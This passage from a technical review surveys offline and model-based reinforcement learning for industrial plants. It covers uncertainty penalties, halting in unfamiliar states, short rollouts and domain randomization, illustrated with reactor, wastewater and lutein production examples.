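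2. Fit all the networks to all the data collected so far.
3. Simulate rollouts, picking one of the networks at random to predict each step.
4. Update the policy with trust-region policy optimization, an RL algorithm that limits how far one update can change the policy.
5. After every five updates, check in how many of the networks the return has improved. Continue while the share is above 70%, and return to step 1 if it stays below that for 25 updates.

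ME-TRPO was tested on six simulated robots, with a physics simulator as the real environment. It performed as well as the best algorithms that learn without a model, using about a hundredth of the data. With a single network in place of the ensemble, the predicted return of a swimming robot rose during policy training while its real return fell, because the policy was exploiting the model's errors. Five networks did better than one, and 10 and 20 did better still. The gain was largest on the robots with the most complex dynamics.

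Neither averaging the networks' predictions at each step nor taking their median prevented overfitting. With both methods, a running robot's performance fell late in training. An average of many networks is still a single model, so a policy can exploit it like any other. Picking a network at random makes the networks' disagreement act like a disturbance the policy must withstand. If a policy for the heated reactor were trained this way, the predicted temperature would exceed 350 K a third of the time once u passed 5. The check in step 5 would also fail, because raising u would improve the return in only two of the three models.

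Kurutach and colleagues acknowledge that each network can still be biased. Their algorithm also collects new data in every round, so data from the real environment corrects some of the errors the policy has found. But plant engineers often have only a fixed set of records. Training on such records without further access to the plant is called offline reinforcement learning.

### MOPO: a penalty on the reward

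Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, designed a method for the offline case. It fits an ensemble to the records, starts short simulated rollouts from recorded states, and trains a policy on recorded and simulated steps together. (Short rollouts can cause these methods to fail even when the dynamics are exact.) Each simulated reward r̂ loses an amount proportional to an uncertainty estimate u:

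$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

The theory behind the penalty builds on the simulation lemma. Suppose that u is never smaller than the total variation distance between the model's and the plant's next-step predictions, and that rewards are at most r_max in size. With λ = γ r_max/(1−γ), the penalized return of every policy is then a lower bound on its return on the plant. Write π̂ for the best policy under the penalized reward, J for the return on the plant, and U(π) for the discounted sum of u along the rollouts of π in the model. Every policy π then satisfies

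$$J(\hat\pi) \ge J(\pi) - 2\lambda\,U(\pi)$$

U(π) should be small for the operators' own policy, because the model was fitted to data from that policy. The new policy therefore can't do much worse than the operators, and it can do better if some better policy stays in conditions where uncertainty is low.

The guarantee requires a large penalty, however. At γ = 0.99 and r_max = 1, λ is 99, so a one-step error of 0.01 lowers the reward by 0.99, almost the most a step can earn. Yu and colleagues also had no estimate that was certain to be large enough, so they left λ for the user to tune. For u, they took the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicted for its own output, a choice they say "lacks theoretical guarantees". A predicted standard deviation is closer to a measure of noise than to ensemble disagreement, which is how the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*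 (2026) describes the penalty in such methods. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) points out that the original work tried only this one estimate and that later researchers compared others.

Yu and colleagues tested MOPO on 12 sets of recorded data from simulated robots. It scored higher than the same algorithm without the uncertainty penalty on 11 of them, though many scores varied widely between training runs. In another task, a four-legged robot had to run at a 30-degree angle using only data from running straight ahead. MOPO earned an average return of 2,531, compared with 14 without the penalty and 2,312 for the best run in the data.

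MOPO did less well on data from one moderately skilled policy. With such data for a two-legged walking robot, it scored 18, while a method that keeps the new policy close to the recorded one scored 81. Yu and colleagues suspect that the actions in this data vary too little for the model to generalize. Actions also vary too little in records from a plant run by one feedback controller.

Near a limit, the protection from a reward penalty also depends on the product price, because the penalty trades uncertainty against profit, whereas a margin added to the predicted temperature does not change with the price. Suppose each unit of u in the heated reactor earns a profit of 1, and the reward subtracts λ times 0.5(u−3)². The penalized profit peaks at u = 3 + 1/λ, so λ = 0.5 puts the peak at the safe value of 5. If the product price then rises by an eighth, the peak moves to 5.25 and the plant reaches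 352.5 K again.

### MOReL: ending the run in unfamiliar conditions

In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) replaced the gradual penalty with a hard cutoff. They fit four networks to the records and computed the largest distance between any two networks' predictions. If it exceeded a threshold, they treated the state and action as unknown, and the simulated run moved to an absorbing state called HALT, where it earned a low reward at every remaining step. They then trained the policy on this altered model.

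In theory, the state that represents the unknown region should have the lowest possible reward, for the same reason as with solver crashes, where ending a run early must never earn more than continuing. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a newer method that is equivalent to planning with such a state but gives it a reward of zero. If an engineer copied that setting for a plant whose rewards are negative because they represent costs, entering the unknown region could earn more than staying out of it.

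For rewards between −R and R, Kidambi and colleagues prove that a policy's return in the altered model exceeds its return on the plant by at most

$$\frac{2\gamma R\,\alpha}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

plus a term for errors in the starting state. Here α is the largest one-step error within the known region. The simulation lemma needs the worst error anywhere, so limiting it to the known region is a real gain, but the dependence on the horizon remains. With γ = 0.99, α = 0.01 and R = 1, the bound is 198, and no two returns can differ by more than 200.

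Kidambi and colleagues also plotted the policy's return in the altered model against its real return throughout training, a check that most studies of hybrid models leave out. The return in the model never substantially exceeded the real return. Without the HALT state, policies trained on the learned model did about as well as earlier offline methods at first. On three of the four robots, performance could then fall quickly after a few hundred updates, which they took as a sign that the policies were exploiting the model's errors.

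The table gives scores for a simulated hopping robot on four datasets, where 0 is a random policy's score and 100 is an expert's.

| Data from | No penalty | MOPO | MOReL | Imitating the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 4.5 | 11.7 | 53.6 | 1.6 |
| One moderately skilled policy | 4.9 | 28.0 | 95.4 | 29.0 |
| All of that policy's training | 49.8 | 67.5 | 93.6 | 11.8 |
| Moderate and expert policies | 56.0 | 23.7 | 108.7 | 111.9 |

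MOReL's strongest results were on the hopper. On a running robot, MOPO scored higher than MOReL on all four datasets, though by a very small margin on one. The two methods use different uncertainty estimates and different RL algorithms, so these scores do not show whether the hard boundary or the measure of disagreement caused the difference in performance.

The threshold has a large effect in the heated reactor. If the policy must stop where the uncertainty 0.5(u−3)² exceeds 0.5 K, u can't go above 4, which reduces profit by 20%. A threshold of 2 K happens to give u = 5. Any threshold above about 2.5 K has no effect, because the model's optimum at u = 5.25 lies within the region that threshold allows.

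The main MOReL experiments used the equivalent of a million time steps of data for each robot. At the three-minute interval of the factory heating network, that is nearly six years of records. Data quality also mattered. A simulated four-legged robot's return was 3,663 with data from a partly trained policy, but 1,001 with data from a random policy.

### How accurate are the estimates?

Penalized training maximizes predicted return minus an uncertainty penalty, so it favors conditions where the model overestimates the policy's return and the uncertainty estimate is too low to offset the error. An estimate that is accurate on average can still be too low at the points training selects.

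*MOBODY* (2025) keeps the basic design, using an ensemble of seven networks and a penalized reward, and finds this sufficient for good performance. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies a version of MOPO to real robots and reports that the ensemble's uncertainty closely follows the trend of the prediction error.

*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) re-examined that robot model and found its uncertainty estimate overconfident by a factor of 33 over rollouts of 100 steps, the length used in training. The estimate was better at ranking errors than at measuring their size. In the heated reactor, an estimate too small by the same factor would need k of about 33 to keep the plant at 350 K. Rescaling the estimate separately for each rollout length almost corrected it for the published model, but worked in only 17 of 36 cases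 on a model that had not seen the test data. The study did not train any policies, so it does not show how much the overconfidence would affect control.

Uncertainty estimates can also fail to rank prediction errors. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) measured how well disagreement among five models ranked their errors. The correlation was 0.68 for actions like those of the policy that performed the task, but 0.03 for random actions. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026), however, describes error outside the data as typically highly correlated with epistemic uncertainty. Both could be true if the correlation holds for small departures from the data and weakens for large ones, and the first study did find that it weakened as actions moved further away. A policy can move far from the data during training. In the first study,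 adding a separate measure of closeness to the data improved the ranking.

Another response is to recalibrate the scale. *UNIQ* (2026) observes that the size of an ensemble's spread depends on the task and corrects it with conformal calibration, which sets the scale from errors on held-out data. UNIQ applies this to estimates of return, not to a dynamics model. Held-out plant records have the same gaps as the training data, so they could not set k for the heated reactor. Tuning k by trial would mean running risky experiments on the plant.

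### Errors that every member shares

Networks fitted to the same records can agree on a wrong answer. In the wastewater example, the feedback controller always sets the extra dose u equal to the excess phosphate y, so any model of the form ây − b̂u fits the records as long as â − b̂ = 0.7. If the members of an ensemble start from different coefficients and training stops at the first good fit, they end at different pairs and disagree about doses that the controller never gave, so the penalty would work as intended.

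Many engineers also use weight decay, which favors small coefficients during training. Of all the pairs that fit, it favors the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, â = 0.35 and b̂ = −0.35. Every member then predicts 0.35y + 0.35u, so they agree at every dose, and all of them wrongly predict that dosing raises phosphate. A policy trained on this ensemble would stop the extra dosing, as in the earlier example, and the uncertainty penalty would be zero throughout.

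A Gaussian process has a similar weakness. Engineers usually fit a separate length scale for each input. Because the dose always equals the phosphate excess in the records, a kernel that depends on both inputs can produce the same correlations between recorded points as one that leaves out the dose, so fitting could yield either. If it yields the kernel without the dose, the variance is as low at doses the plant has never received as at those it has.

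Ensemble members can also share errors that don't come from fitting. A temperature sensor that reads 2 K low biases every network in the same way, and all members of a hybrid-model ensemble may use the same incomplete list of reactions. Adding members does not remove these errors. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) trains a pool of 100 models and assigns each a probability, which represents the uncertainty more fully, but all 100 are trained on one dataset. It is more useful to vary the assumptions, for instance by giving members different reaction networks, or to make small random changes to the plant's inputs, as with the phosphate doses. A safety check that uses the same models while the plant is running will share their errors.

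### A test on lutein production

Process engineers were using the idea before deep ensembles existed. In 2005, Lee and Lee estimated how much data lay near each state and action and adjusted the controller's estimate of future return accordingly. According to Mowbray and colleagues, this kept optimization from exploiting errors in that estimate but did not account for operating constraints or the accuracy of the underlying model.

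Mowbray and colleagues' own study covers both. In it, microalgae produce lutein, a yellow pigment, in batches of six daily steps. The policy sets the light intensity and nitrate feed. The reward favors lutein at the end of the batch and penalizes leftover nitrate and abrupt changes in the controls. Three constraints limit the biomass, the ratio of lutein to biomass, and how low the nitrate may fall. The plant is a set of differential equations with about 5% uncertainty in six parameters, so the whole study is a simulation.

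The training data came from 32 simulated batches with widely spread control settings, and one Gaussian process was fitted to each of the three concentrations. In training rollouts, each next state is sampled from the prediction and added to the data before the following step. Each rollout therefore follows a single function consistent with the data, whereas ME-TRPO switches models at every step.

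The variance of the Gaussian process enters the reward in two places. It first sets a back-off from each constraint. If Σ is the predicted variance of the constrained quantity and ι the permitted probability of violation, the back-off is

$$\varepsilon = \xi\sqrt{\frac{1-\iota}{\iota}}\,\sqrt{\Sigma}$$

The square-root factor comes from the Cantelli-Chebyshev inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance. Mowbray and colleagues allowed a violation probability of 0.001 for each batch, divided equally among the three constraints. This gives a back-off of about 55 standard deviations, whereas a normal distribution needs about 3.4 for the same probability. They therefore multiply each constraint's back-off by its own number ξ between 0 and 1. To tune these numbers, they train policies with several settings, score each policy on profit and on how closely its rate of constraint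 satisfaction matches the target, and use Bayesian optimization to choose the next setting to try.

The reward also penalizes the predicted variance directly. At each step, it subtracts 300 times the ratio of each concentration's predicted variance to its variance in the data. A predicted standard deviation one-tenth of that in the data lowers the reward by 3 points per concentration, which is substantial when a good batch scores about 15.

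Mowbray and colleagues compared the policy with two conventional methods, nonlinear MPC and open-loop optimization, which plans the whole batch in advance and ignores later measurements. They ran each method 500 times on the simulated plant.

| Controller | Average score | Runs that met all constraints |
|---|---|---|
| RL policy | 15.23 | 100% |
| Open-loop optimization, four starting points | 16.61 to 16.68 | 4.8% to 6.8% |
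| Nonlinear MPC | 11.58 | 14.8% |

The policy scored 15.29 in the Gaussian process model, only 0.4% more than on the simulated plant, so there is little sign that it exploited the model. Its caution lowered its score by 8% to 9% compared with the open-loop score. It had no violations in 500 runs, but the true violation rate could still be as high as about 0.6% at 95% confidence, six times the target.

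The comparison with MPC provides little evidence about the merits of RL. Both conventional methods used the correct equations with average parameter values but ignored uncertainty, so they planned right up to the constraints. The MPC controller often found no feasible plan and had to solve a substitute problem that minimized violations, which explains most of its low score. Mowbray and colleagues note that the benchmarks do not represent current methods such as stochastic MPC, which also keeps a back-off from the constraints.

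It is also unclear whether the gain came from feedback or from the Gaussian process's description of uncertainty. The policy's control actions were almost identical in every run, which favors the second explanation. The policy seems to have made little use of the measurements and may have worked much like a fixed plan with a good safety margin. Neither benchmark was a policy trained on the same Gaussian process without the variance terms, so how much those terms contributed is unknown.

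The data were also favorable because the 32 batches were designed to cover the whole range of permitted controls, a range that plant records rarely cover. Mowbray and colleagues warn that performance would probably deteriorate if a batch started from a state poorly represented in training.

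## Do short simulated rollouts prevent exploitation?

An uncertainty penalty lets a simulated run continue into poorly known conditions but reduces the reward there. With short rollouts, the run instead stops after a few steps, before the model's errors have built up, and a learned estimate supplies the return after that point. This limits the growth of model errors, but training can also exploit errors in the learned estimate.

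### Branching from recorded states

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into an algorithm, model-based policy optimization (MBPO), in *When to Trust Your Model*. MBPO runs the policy in the real environment and fits a model, an ensemble of neural networks, to the recorded data. It then picks recorded states at random, simulates k steps from each one under the current policy, and trains the policy on those steps. Because rollouts can start anywhere in an episode, the model never has to simulate a whole episode.

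Training uses soft actor-critic, which learns a value function Q(s, a). This function estimates the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Each simulated step from s to s′ with reward r moves the estimate towards a target:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\,Q(s',\pi(s'))$$

RL researchers call this bootstrapping, because the target contains the function's own estimate for the next state. Along a k-step rollout, the updates combine into

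$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{k-1} + \gamma^k\,Q(s_k,\pi(s_k))$$

so the model supplies k rewards and the value function supplies the rest.

Janner and colleagues also bounded how far the return of such branched rollouts can exceed the real return. Let ε_m be the model's average one-step error under the new policy, and ε_π the largest difference between the new policy and the one that collected the data, both as total variation distances. With rewards no larger than r_max in size and h = 1/(1−γ), their bound simplifies to

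$$2\,r_{\max}\,h\,(\gamma^k h\,\varepsilon_\pi + k\,\varepsilon_m)$$

The first term falls as rollouts get longer, because the result depends less on the states the old policy visited. The second term grows as model errors accumulate. Adding one more step to a k-step rollout lowers the bound as long as γᵏε_π is larger than ε_m. With γ = 0.99 and ε_π = 0.1, the best length is 230 steps when ε_m is 0.01, 11 steps when it is 0.09, and zero once it reaches 0.1. The bound shows only the direction of the trade-off, because even at 230 steps it is about 660 times r_max, while two returns can differ by at most 200 times r_max.

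A model's error under a new policy is hard to know before that policy has run. When Janner and colleagues used a worst-case estimate of this error, based on the old data, the best rollout length was always zero, which means not using the model at all. They justified using the model by measuring its error, which grew as the policy moved away from the data, but more slowly when the model had more training data.

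Janner and colleagues tested MBPO on simulated robots. It trained a four-legged robot in 300,000 steps to the level that soft actor-critic alone reached after 3 million. On a hopping robot, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, and single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps worked less well, although the model was still accurate over that length, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning. The trained hopping policy's returns in the model correlated closely with its returns in the real environment, and across all the robots the model tended to underestimate returns. They concluded that a policy may not exploit the model at all if rollouts are short enough.

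That conclusion comes from a setting where the policy kept collecting real data, which could correct overly optimistic estimates. It also depends on the task. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (2024) found that single-step MBPO beat soft actor-critic on six robot tasks from one benchmark suite but made no progress on six tasks from another, where soft actor-critic improved.

Short rollouts also cannot remove an error that appears in a single step. The heated reactor's model is 2.5 K wrong after one step at u = 5.25, so a policy trained on single-step rollouts would choose that input too.

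### Failure with a perfect model

Offline methods such as MOPO adopted the branched rollouts and added an uncertainty penalty, on the theory that model errors were the only remaining obstacle. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this theory in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the learned model with the robots' exact dynamics and changing nothing else. The table gives scores for MOBILE, a leading penalized method, and for RAVL, the remedy Sims and colleagues propose.

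| Robot and data | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, exact dynamics | RAVL, exact dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running, moderate policy | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Hopping, moderate policy | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopping, moderate and expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walking, moderate policy | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
| Walking, moderate and expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

With exact dynamics, MOBILE's score fell by more than 80% on five of the nine datasets and by 20% to 31% on two others. Other uncertainty-penalized methods would give the same results, because an exact model has no uncertainty and every penalty becomes zero. An engineer with an exact simulator would normally run full episodes, so the experiment is a diagnostic test rather than a realistic use of these methods.

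The failure comes from the last state of each rollout. Training updates the value of every earlier state but uses the last one only in a target. This is harmless if other rollouts pass through the same state earlier. Sims and colleagues call a state edge-of-reach if some policy can reach it at the final step k but no policy can reach it sooner. Training never updates the value of such a state, so the value is whatever the network extrapolates. The policy favors actions with high values, so it moves toward states that the network overrates. The updates then pass the error back to earlier states, reducing it only by a factor of γ per step.

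In a constructed example, a reactor's records cover 320 K to 330 K, the policy can change the temperature by at most 1 K per step, and rollouts start from recorded states and last five steps. A rollout can therefore exceed 334 K only at its last step and can never exceed 335 K. The simulator exactly reproduces the reactor's trip at 336 K, but no rollout reaches it. If profit rises with temperature, the value network may well extrapolate the rise, and the policy then learns to keep heating. On the plant, it would reach 335 K and trip the reactor at the next step. The policy would have exploited an error in the value function, even though the model has no error.

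Sims and colleagues reproduced the failure in a two-dimensional task with exact dynamics, using 10-step rollouts and 30-step episodes. The policy improved at first, then drifted towards edge-of-reach states until its behaviour no longer followed the reward. The failure disappeared when they supplied the correct values at those states, which made up 0.4% of the states seen in training.

Such correct values are not available in practice. RAVL instead trains several value functions, ten in most of the experiments, and uses the lowest estimate in each target. Their estimates differ most where the functions have had no updates, so taking the minimum lowers the value of edge-of-reach states. RAVL scored between 76 and 109 on all nine datasets with exact dynamics, and it largely matched MOBILE with learned models.

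Sims and colleagues argue that the earlier penalties worked mainly by accident, because model uncertainty tends to be high in the same places as edge-of-reach states. If so, some of the gain Yu and colleagues got from MOPO's penalty came from correcting values. The direct evidence for this overlap is modest. The correlation between MOPO's penalty and the disagreement among RAVL's value functions was 0.27 to 0.49 on three datasets. Sims and colleagues also say that the models in these benchmarks are very accurate, so a plant surrogate may well need both an uncertainty penalty and value correction. On tasks with camera images, they kept a model-uncertainty penalty alongside RAVL because it improved the results.

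Controllers that plan while they run can have the same weakness. *Dream-MPC* plans only three steps ahead and adds a learned estimate of the value of everything after that. It cites a 2026 finding that its predecessor, TD-MPC2, overestimates these values. It subtracts a penalty where its value functions disagree.

### Telling a value error from a model error

A failure that looks like model exploitation may therefore come from the value function. Let Q̂ be the return that the value function predicts for a policy, Ĵ the average return when the policy runs for full episodes in the model, and J its return on the plant. Then

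$$\hat Q - J = (\hat Q - \hat J) + (\hat J - J)$$

The first bracket is the value function's error and the second is the model's error. An engineer can compute the first without running the plant. If the value function predicts 80 and full simulated episodes give 50, the value function overestimates the return in the model. If both give 80 and the plant gives 50, the error comes from the model. The three figures are comparable only if they use the same starting states and discount factor.

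A check that needs less computation is to compare the estimated values with the largest possible return. If the reward per step cannot exceed 1 and γ is 0.99, any value above 100 is impossible, whatever the model predicts. In Sims and colleagues' experiments, values grew beyond 10¹⁰. Model errors could have caused this only if the simulated rewards had been around 10⁸ per step, but those rewards stayed below 10 and were no higher than the real ones. The check misses moderate errors, which show up only in full episodes.

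In a simulation study, a second model represents the plant, so researchers can repeat the test with exact dynamics by training the policy on that model with the same short rollouts. If the policy still fails, errors in the surrogate can't explain the failure.

### Making rollouts longer

Several later methods lengthen the rollouts to depend less on the value function. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adapts the length of each rollout to the model's uncertainty. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar rule for offline training, with no fixed maximum length and no uncertainty penalty. A rollout stops when the disagreement among 100 networks exceeds a threshold taken from their disagreement on the recorded data.

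| Stop when disagreement exceeds | Average score, 12 robot datasets |
|---|---|
| The highest value in the records | 80.1 |
| The 99.9th percentile | 69.6 |
| The 99th percentile | 45.1 |
| The 90th percentile | 22.5 |

With a stricter threshold, rollouts were shorter and scores collapsed because the value function greatly overestimated returns. With the loosest threshold, the longest quarter of rollouts typically ran for at least 64 to 512 steps. Layer normalization, which rescales values inside each network and limits how far one prediction can move the state, helped make these long rollouts possible. Without it, predicted states diverged within about ten steps in a test on one dataset.

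The best penalized method averaged 83.6 on the same datasets, so long rollouts did not score highest overall. They did worst on narrow-coverage data from moderately skilled policies, where they were among the best methods on only 3 of 15 datasets. Records from a plant under one feedback controller also have narrow coverage. On one narrow-coverage dataset from a hopping robot, adding a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Ni and colleagues also tuned two settings for each dataset by running the finished policies in the true environment, which would require repeated trials on a plant.

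*Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of predictions instead. Its model takes ten actions at once and predicts the state ten steps later, so a 100-step rollout needs ten predictions. The policy chooses among action sequences that imitate the recorded ones, which keeps the model close to its data. Four earlier model-based methods scored 0% or 1% on three long robot tasks. The new method reached 99% and 30% on two of them but 0% on the third, where a humanoid walks through a large maze. Those tasks used 100 million recorded steps, which a plant sampled every three minutes would take about 570 years to produce. With one million steps, the method still had the best average on four of five groups of shorter tasks.

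### Slow plants and batches

A five-step rollout may cover much of a robot's stride but very little of what happens in a plant. The factory heating network studied by Lademann and colleagues has a three-minute control interval. If every step earned the same reward and γ were 0.99, the value function would have to estimate the following shares of the return for rollouts on such a plant.

| Rollout length | Plant time | Share left to the value function |
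|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 3 minutes | 99% |
| 5 steps | 15 minutes | 95% |
| 15 steps | 45 minutes | 86% |
| 100 steps | 5 hours | 37% |
| 480 steps | 24 hours | 0.8% |

In the wastewater example, five two-minute steps of extra dosing lower phosphate by only 0.025 mg/L, compared with 1.2 mg/L over eight hours. The value function has to learn nearly all of the benefit by passing estimates from one short rollout to the next.

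Batch processes are harder still, because the reward may come only at the end. In a batch of 480 steps, a five-step rollout includes the final reward only if it starts in the last five steps, about 1% of possible starting points. At γ = 0.99, the final reward would be discounted to less than 1% of its size at the start of the batch, so an engineer would set γ close to 1. Errors in the value function then pass back through the batch almost undiminished. If the new policy runs the batch hotter than any in the records, short rollouts may never reach the end of such a batch, leaving only the value function to estimate the final quality.

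Leaving out the value function does not solve the problem. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs a task that lasts three steps longer than the learner's window of H steps. A policy that collects immediate rewards is optimal within the window but not over the whole task. More data would not correct this, because the wrong policy scores higher on the shortened objective.

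Simulating the whole batch avoids both problems if the model stays accurate for that long. Accuracy is easier to maintain when the policy acts rarely, as in the lutein process studied by Mowbray and colleagues, which has only six daily steps. Rollouts can also be longer when the effects of disturbances on the plant die out, because prediction errors then level off instead of growing.

Most direct comparisons of rollout length come from simulated robots and other standard control problems, so they give little guidance on the right length for a plant. *Physics-informed Dyna-Style Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Control* (2021) compared rollouts of 3, 8, 40 and 120 steps on a simulated control problem, using a model trained partly on physical equations. Eight steps gave the best results at almost every stage of training. Policies trained on rollouts of 40 steps or more were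 hard to improve, even when training continued without the model.

With short rollouts, enforcing safety limits also depends on learned values. *DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) trained policies for real coal-fired power units on simulated rollouts that started from plant records. It discarded simulated steps where small input changes strongly altered the model's output and penalized steps unlike the recorded data. It used a pair of value functions to estimate future reward and separately estimated the future cost of violating constraints such as pressure limits. It took the lower of the two reward estimates, as RAVL does with its ensemble, but did not do the same for cost because a low estimate could hide a coming violation. An ensemble for safety costs should therefore use the highest estimate.

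## Does training on many randomized simulators give a policy that works on the plant?

Short rollouts limit how far a simulated run can drift from the plant. Domain randomization keeps the runs long but varies the simulator. Each training episode draws values for uncertain parameters, such as a reaction rate or a heat-transfer coefficient, from a chosen range, and one policy has to work with all of them. This protects well against wrong parameter values inside that range but does little against errors that all the simulators share. A wide range also reduces profit.

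### Average, tail and worst case

Let ξ stand for the simulator's parameters, p for the distribution they come from, and J(π; ξ) for the average return of policy π in the simulator with parameters ξ. The textbook objective, as *Physical AI* (2026) gives it, is

$$\max_\pi \; E_{\xi\sim p}\,[\,J(\pi;\xi)\,]$$

Robust optimization maximizes the lowest return in any simulator instead of the average over all of them. Tail-risk objectives fall between these two. The most common one, conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), is the average of the worst returns, for example the worst 20%.

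Suppose the simulator computes the heated reactor's temperature as 300 + bu, and the engineer has set b to 9.5 instead of the plant's 10. The optimal input in the simulator is then u = 5.26, which heats the plant to 352.6 K, above its 350 K limit. If b instead varies uniformly between 9 and 11 during training, the same input breaks the limit in 75% of the simulators, and the penalties outweigh the extra profit. The following inputs are optimal if each unit of u earns 1 and each kelvin above the limit incurs a penalty of 0.2.

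| Training objective | Input u | Plant temperature (K) | Simulators above 350 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator, b = 9.5 | 5.26 | 352.6 | none |
| Average over b from 9 to 11 | 4.98 | 349.8 | 48% |
| Worst 20% of returns | 4.62 | 346.2 | 9% |
| Worst case | 4.55 | 345.5 | none |

The average objective allows violations in nearly half the simulators because the penalty for small ones is less than the profit they bring. If the plant's b were 11 instead of 10, the average policy would take it to 354.7 K. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about robots, that a safety cost averaged over simulators can underestimate the cost in reality. It adds that worst-case training is hard partly because the simulator with the lowest reward may not be the one with the highest safety cost.

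Their method keeps the average but makes the safety cost pessimistic. At each training step, it tries the current action in several randomized simulators and adds a penalty proportional to the variance of the predicted next states. On two real robots, the resulting policies stayed within their safety limits without training on the robots and performed at least as well as policies from ordinary randomization. Like an ensemble penalty, this one is zero wherever the simulators agree, even if they are all wrong.

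### Errors that every simulator shares

Suppose every simulator of the heated reactor also subtracts the false term 0.5(u−3)² above u = 3. If b varies by only 2% either way, even optimizing the worst-case objective gives u = 5.12, and the plant reaches 351.2 K. If b varies by 10%, it gives u = 4.67, and the plant stays at 346.7 K. The margin meant for b happens to cover the error from the false term too. But if the plant's b were 11, it would need that margin for b alone, and u = 4.67 would bring it to 351.4 K.

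Varying seven physical parameters, as Wang and colleagues did for the SPARC tokamak, does not correct an error in an equation that is the same in every training run. Engineers can also randomize the equations, for instance by including a side reaction in only some simulators, but this only covers errors they have thought of.

### How wide should the ranges be?

A wide range of simulator parameters is more likely to include the plant, but it forces the policy to be cautious. In the reactor, the worst-case policy gives up 9% of the profit if b varies by 10%, 17% if b varies by 20%, and 23% if b varies by 30%.

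Robot studies have found a similar drawback. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared three sets of randomization ranges for a walking robot. The error in forward speed was 0.35 m/s with the narrow ranges, 0.20 with the middle ones and 0.27 with the wide ones. In *GzDRL* (2026), a simulated drone had to balance a pendulum while its mass, inertia and motor response varied by up to 10%. Over 1,000 randomized flights, a policy trained with such variation scored 643 and one trained on fixed values scored 440. The policy trained on fixed values had scored 428 in training, so the variation did not hurt it, and the gap may not be due to robustness alone.

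Theory gives little help in choosing a range. According to *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025), the known bound on the loss from uniform randomization grows as N³ log N, where N is the number of candidate simulators, so doubling N raises the bound more than eightfold. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) reports that all known bounds of this kind assume a finite set of actions, whereas a valve can take any position.

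*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the important parameters as accurately as practical and randomizing only what remains uncertain. *Physical AI* describes an alternative that automatically widens each parameter's range whenever the policy performs well enough on the current one. The final width depends on what the policy can handle, so it isn't evidence that the plant's parameters fall within the range.

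Other methods fit the distribution of parameters to data from the real system. With plant records, these methods have the feedback problem from the wastewater example, where many pairs of coefficients fit the records equally well. A fitted distribution is useful only if it keeps all those pairs, including the correct one. *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (2026) also lists methods that adjust the distribution using trials on the real system, and cites a result in which 20 to 50 real episodes substantially improved a pendulum policy. That many trials would take about five months to a year on the factory heating network, where each episode lasts seven days.

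Whatever the randomization range, training should keep drawing new simulators. *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (Nguyen-Le and Matni, 2026) proved that, for linear systems with quadratic costs, training can converge to the best controller if it draws new simulators at every update. Drawing new simulators also gave better and more consistent controllers than training on a fixed set.

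### Policies with memory

If b stays constant during an episode, a policy with memory can identify it and avoid most of the performance lost to caution. It could run the heated reactor at u = 4, measure 340 K, infer that b is 10, and then raise u to 5. As and colleagues note that the best policy for a randomized family may need past measurements as well as the current state. For linear systems, *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) proves that training converges for policies that use a fixed window of past data.

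McClement, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning for the Tuning of PI Controllers*, built such a policy to adjust the two settings of a proportional-integral (PI) controller, the standard plant controller, which responds to the current error and the sum of past errors. They trained it on simple simulated processes with gains and time constants between 0.25 and 1 and a delay of up to one time constant. During training, the value estimate used the true parameters, but the policy received only process data.

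The policy's memory consists of 100 numbers. After the policy had controlled a range of processes, two combinations of these numbers accounted for 98% of their variance and corresponded to the gain and the time constant. At the start of an episode, the memory was in the region associated with high gain, so the policy began with small moves.

Learning the parameters takes time and requires the process to move. Fast, high-gain processes needed one setpoint change before the settings came within 10% of their final values, and slow, low-gain ones needed 13, although the settings were already reasonable after the first. When the time constant drifted from 0.4 to 1.0, within the training range, the policy's tracking error was 11 times lower than with fixed settings. The policy also did well on a simulated pair of nonlinear tanks that were slower than the training processes, but McClement and colleagues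 did not run it on a real process.

Memory can also let a policy exploit a simulator error that a more cautious policy would have kept from causing harm. Suppose again that every reactor simulator contains the false term. A policy with memory that observes 340 K at u = 4 now infers that b is 10.125 and sets u to 5.17, which takes the plant to 351.7 K. By the time the next measurement leads it to reduce u to 4.97, the reactor has already crossed its limit. The worst-case policy without memory, trained on b from 9 to 11, would have held the reactor at 346.7 K.

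### Controlling metabolism in E. coli

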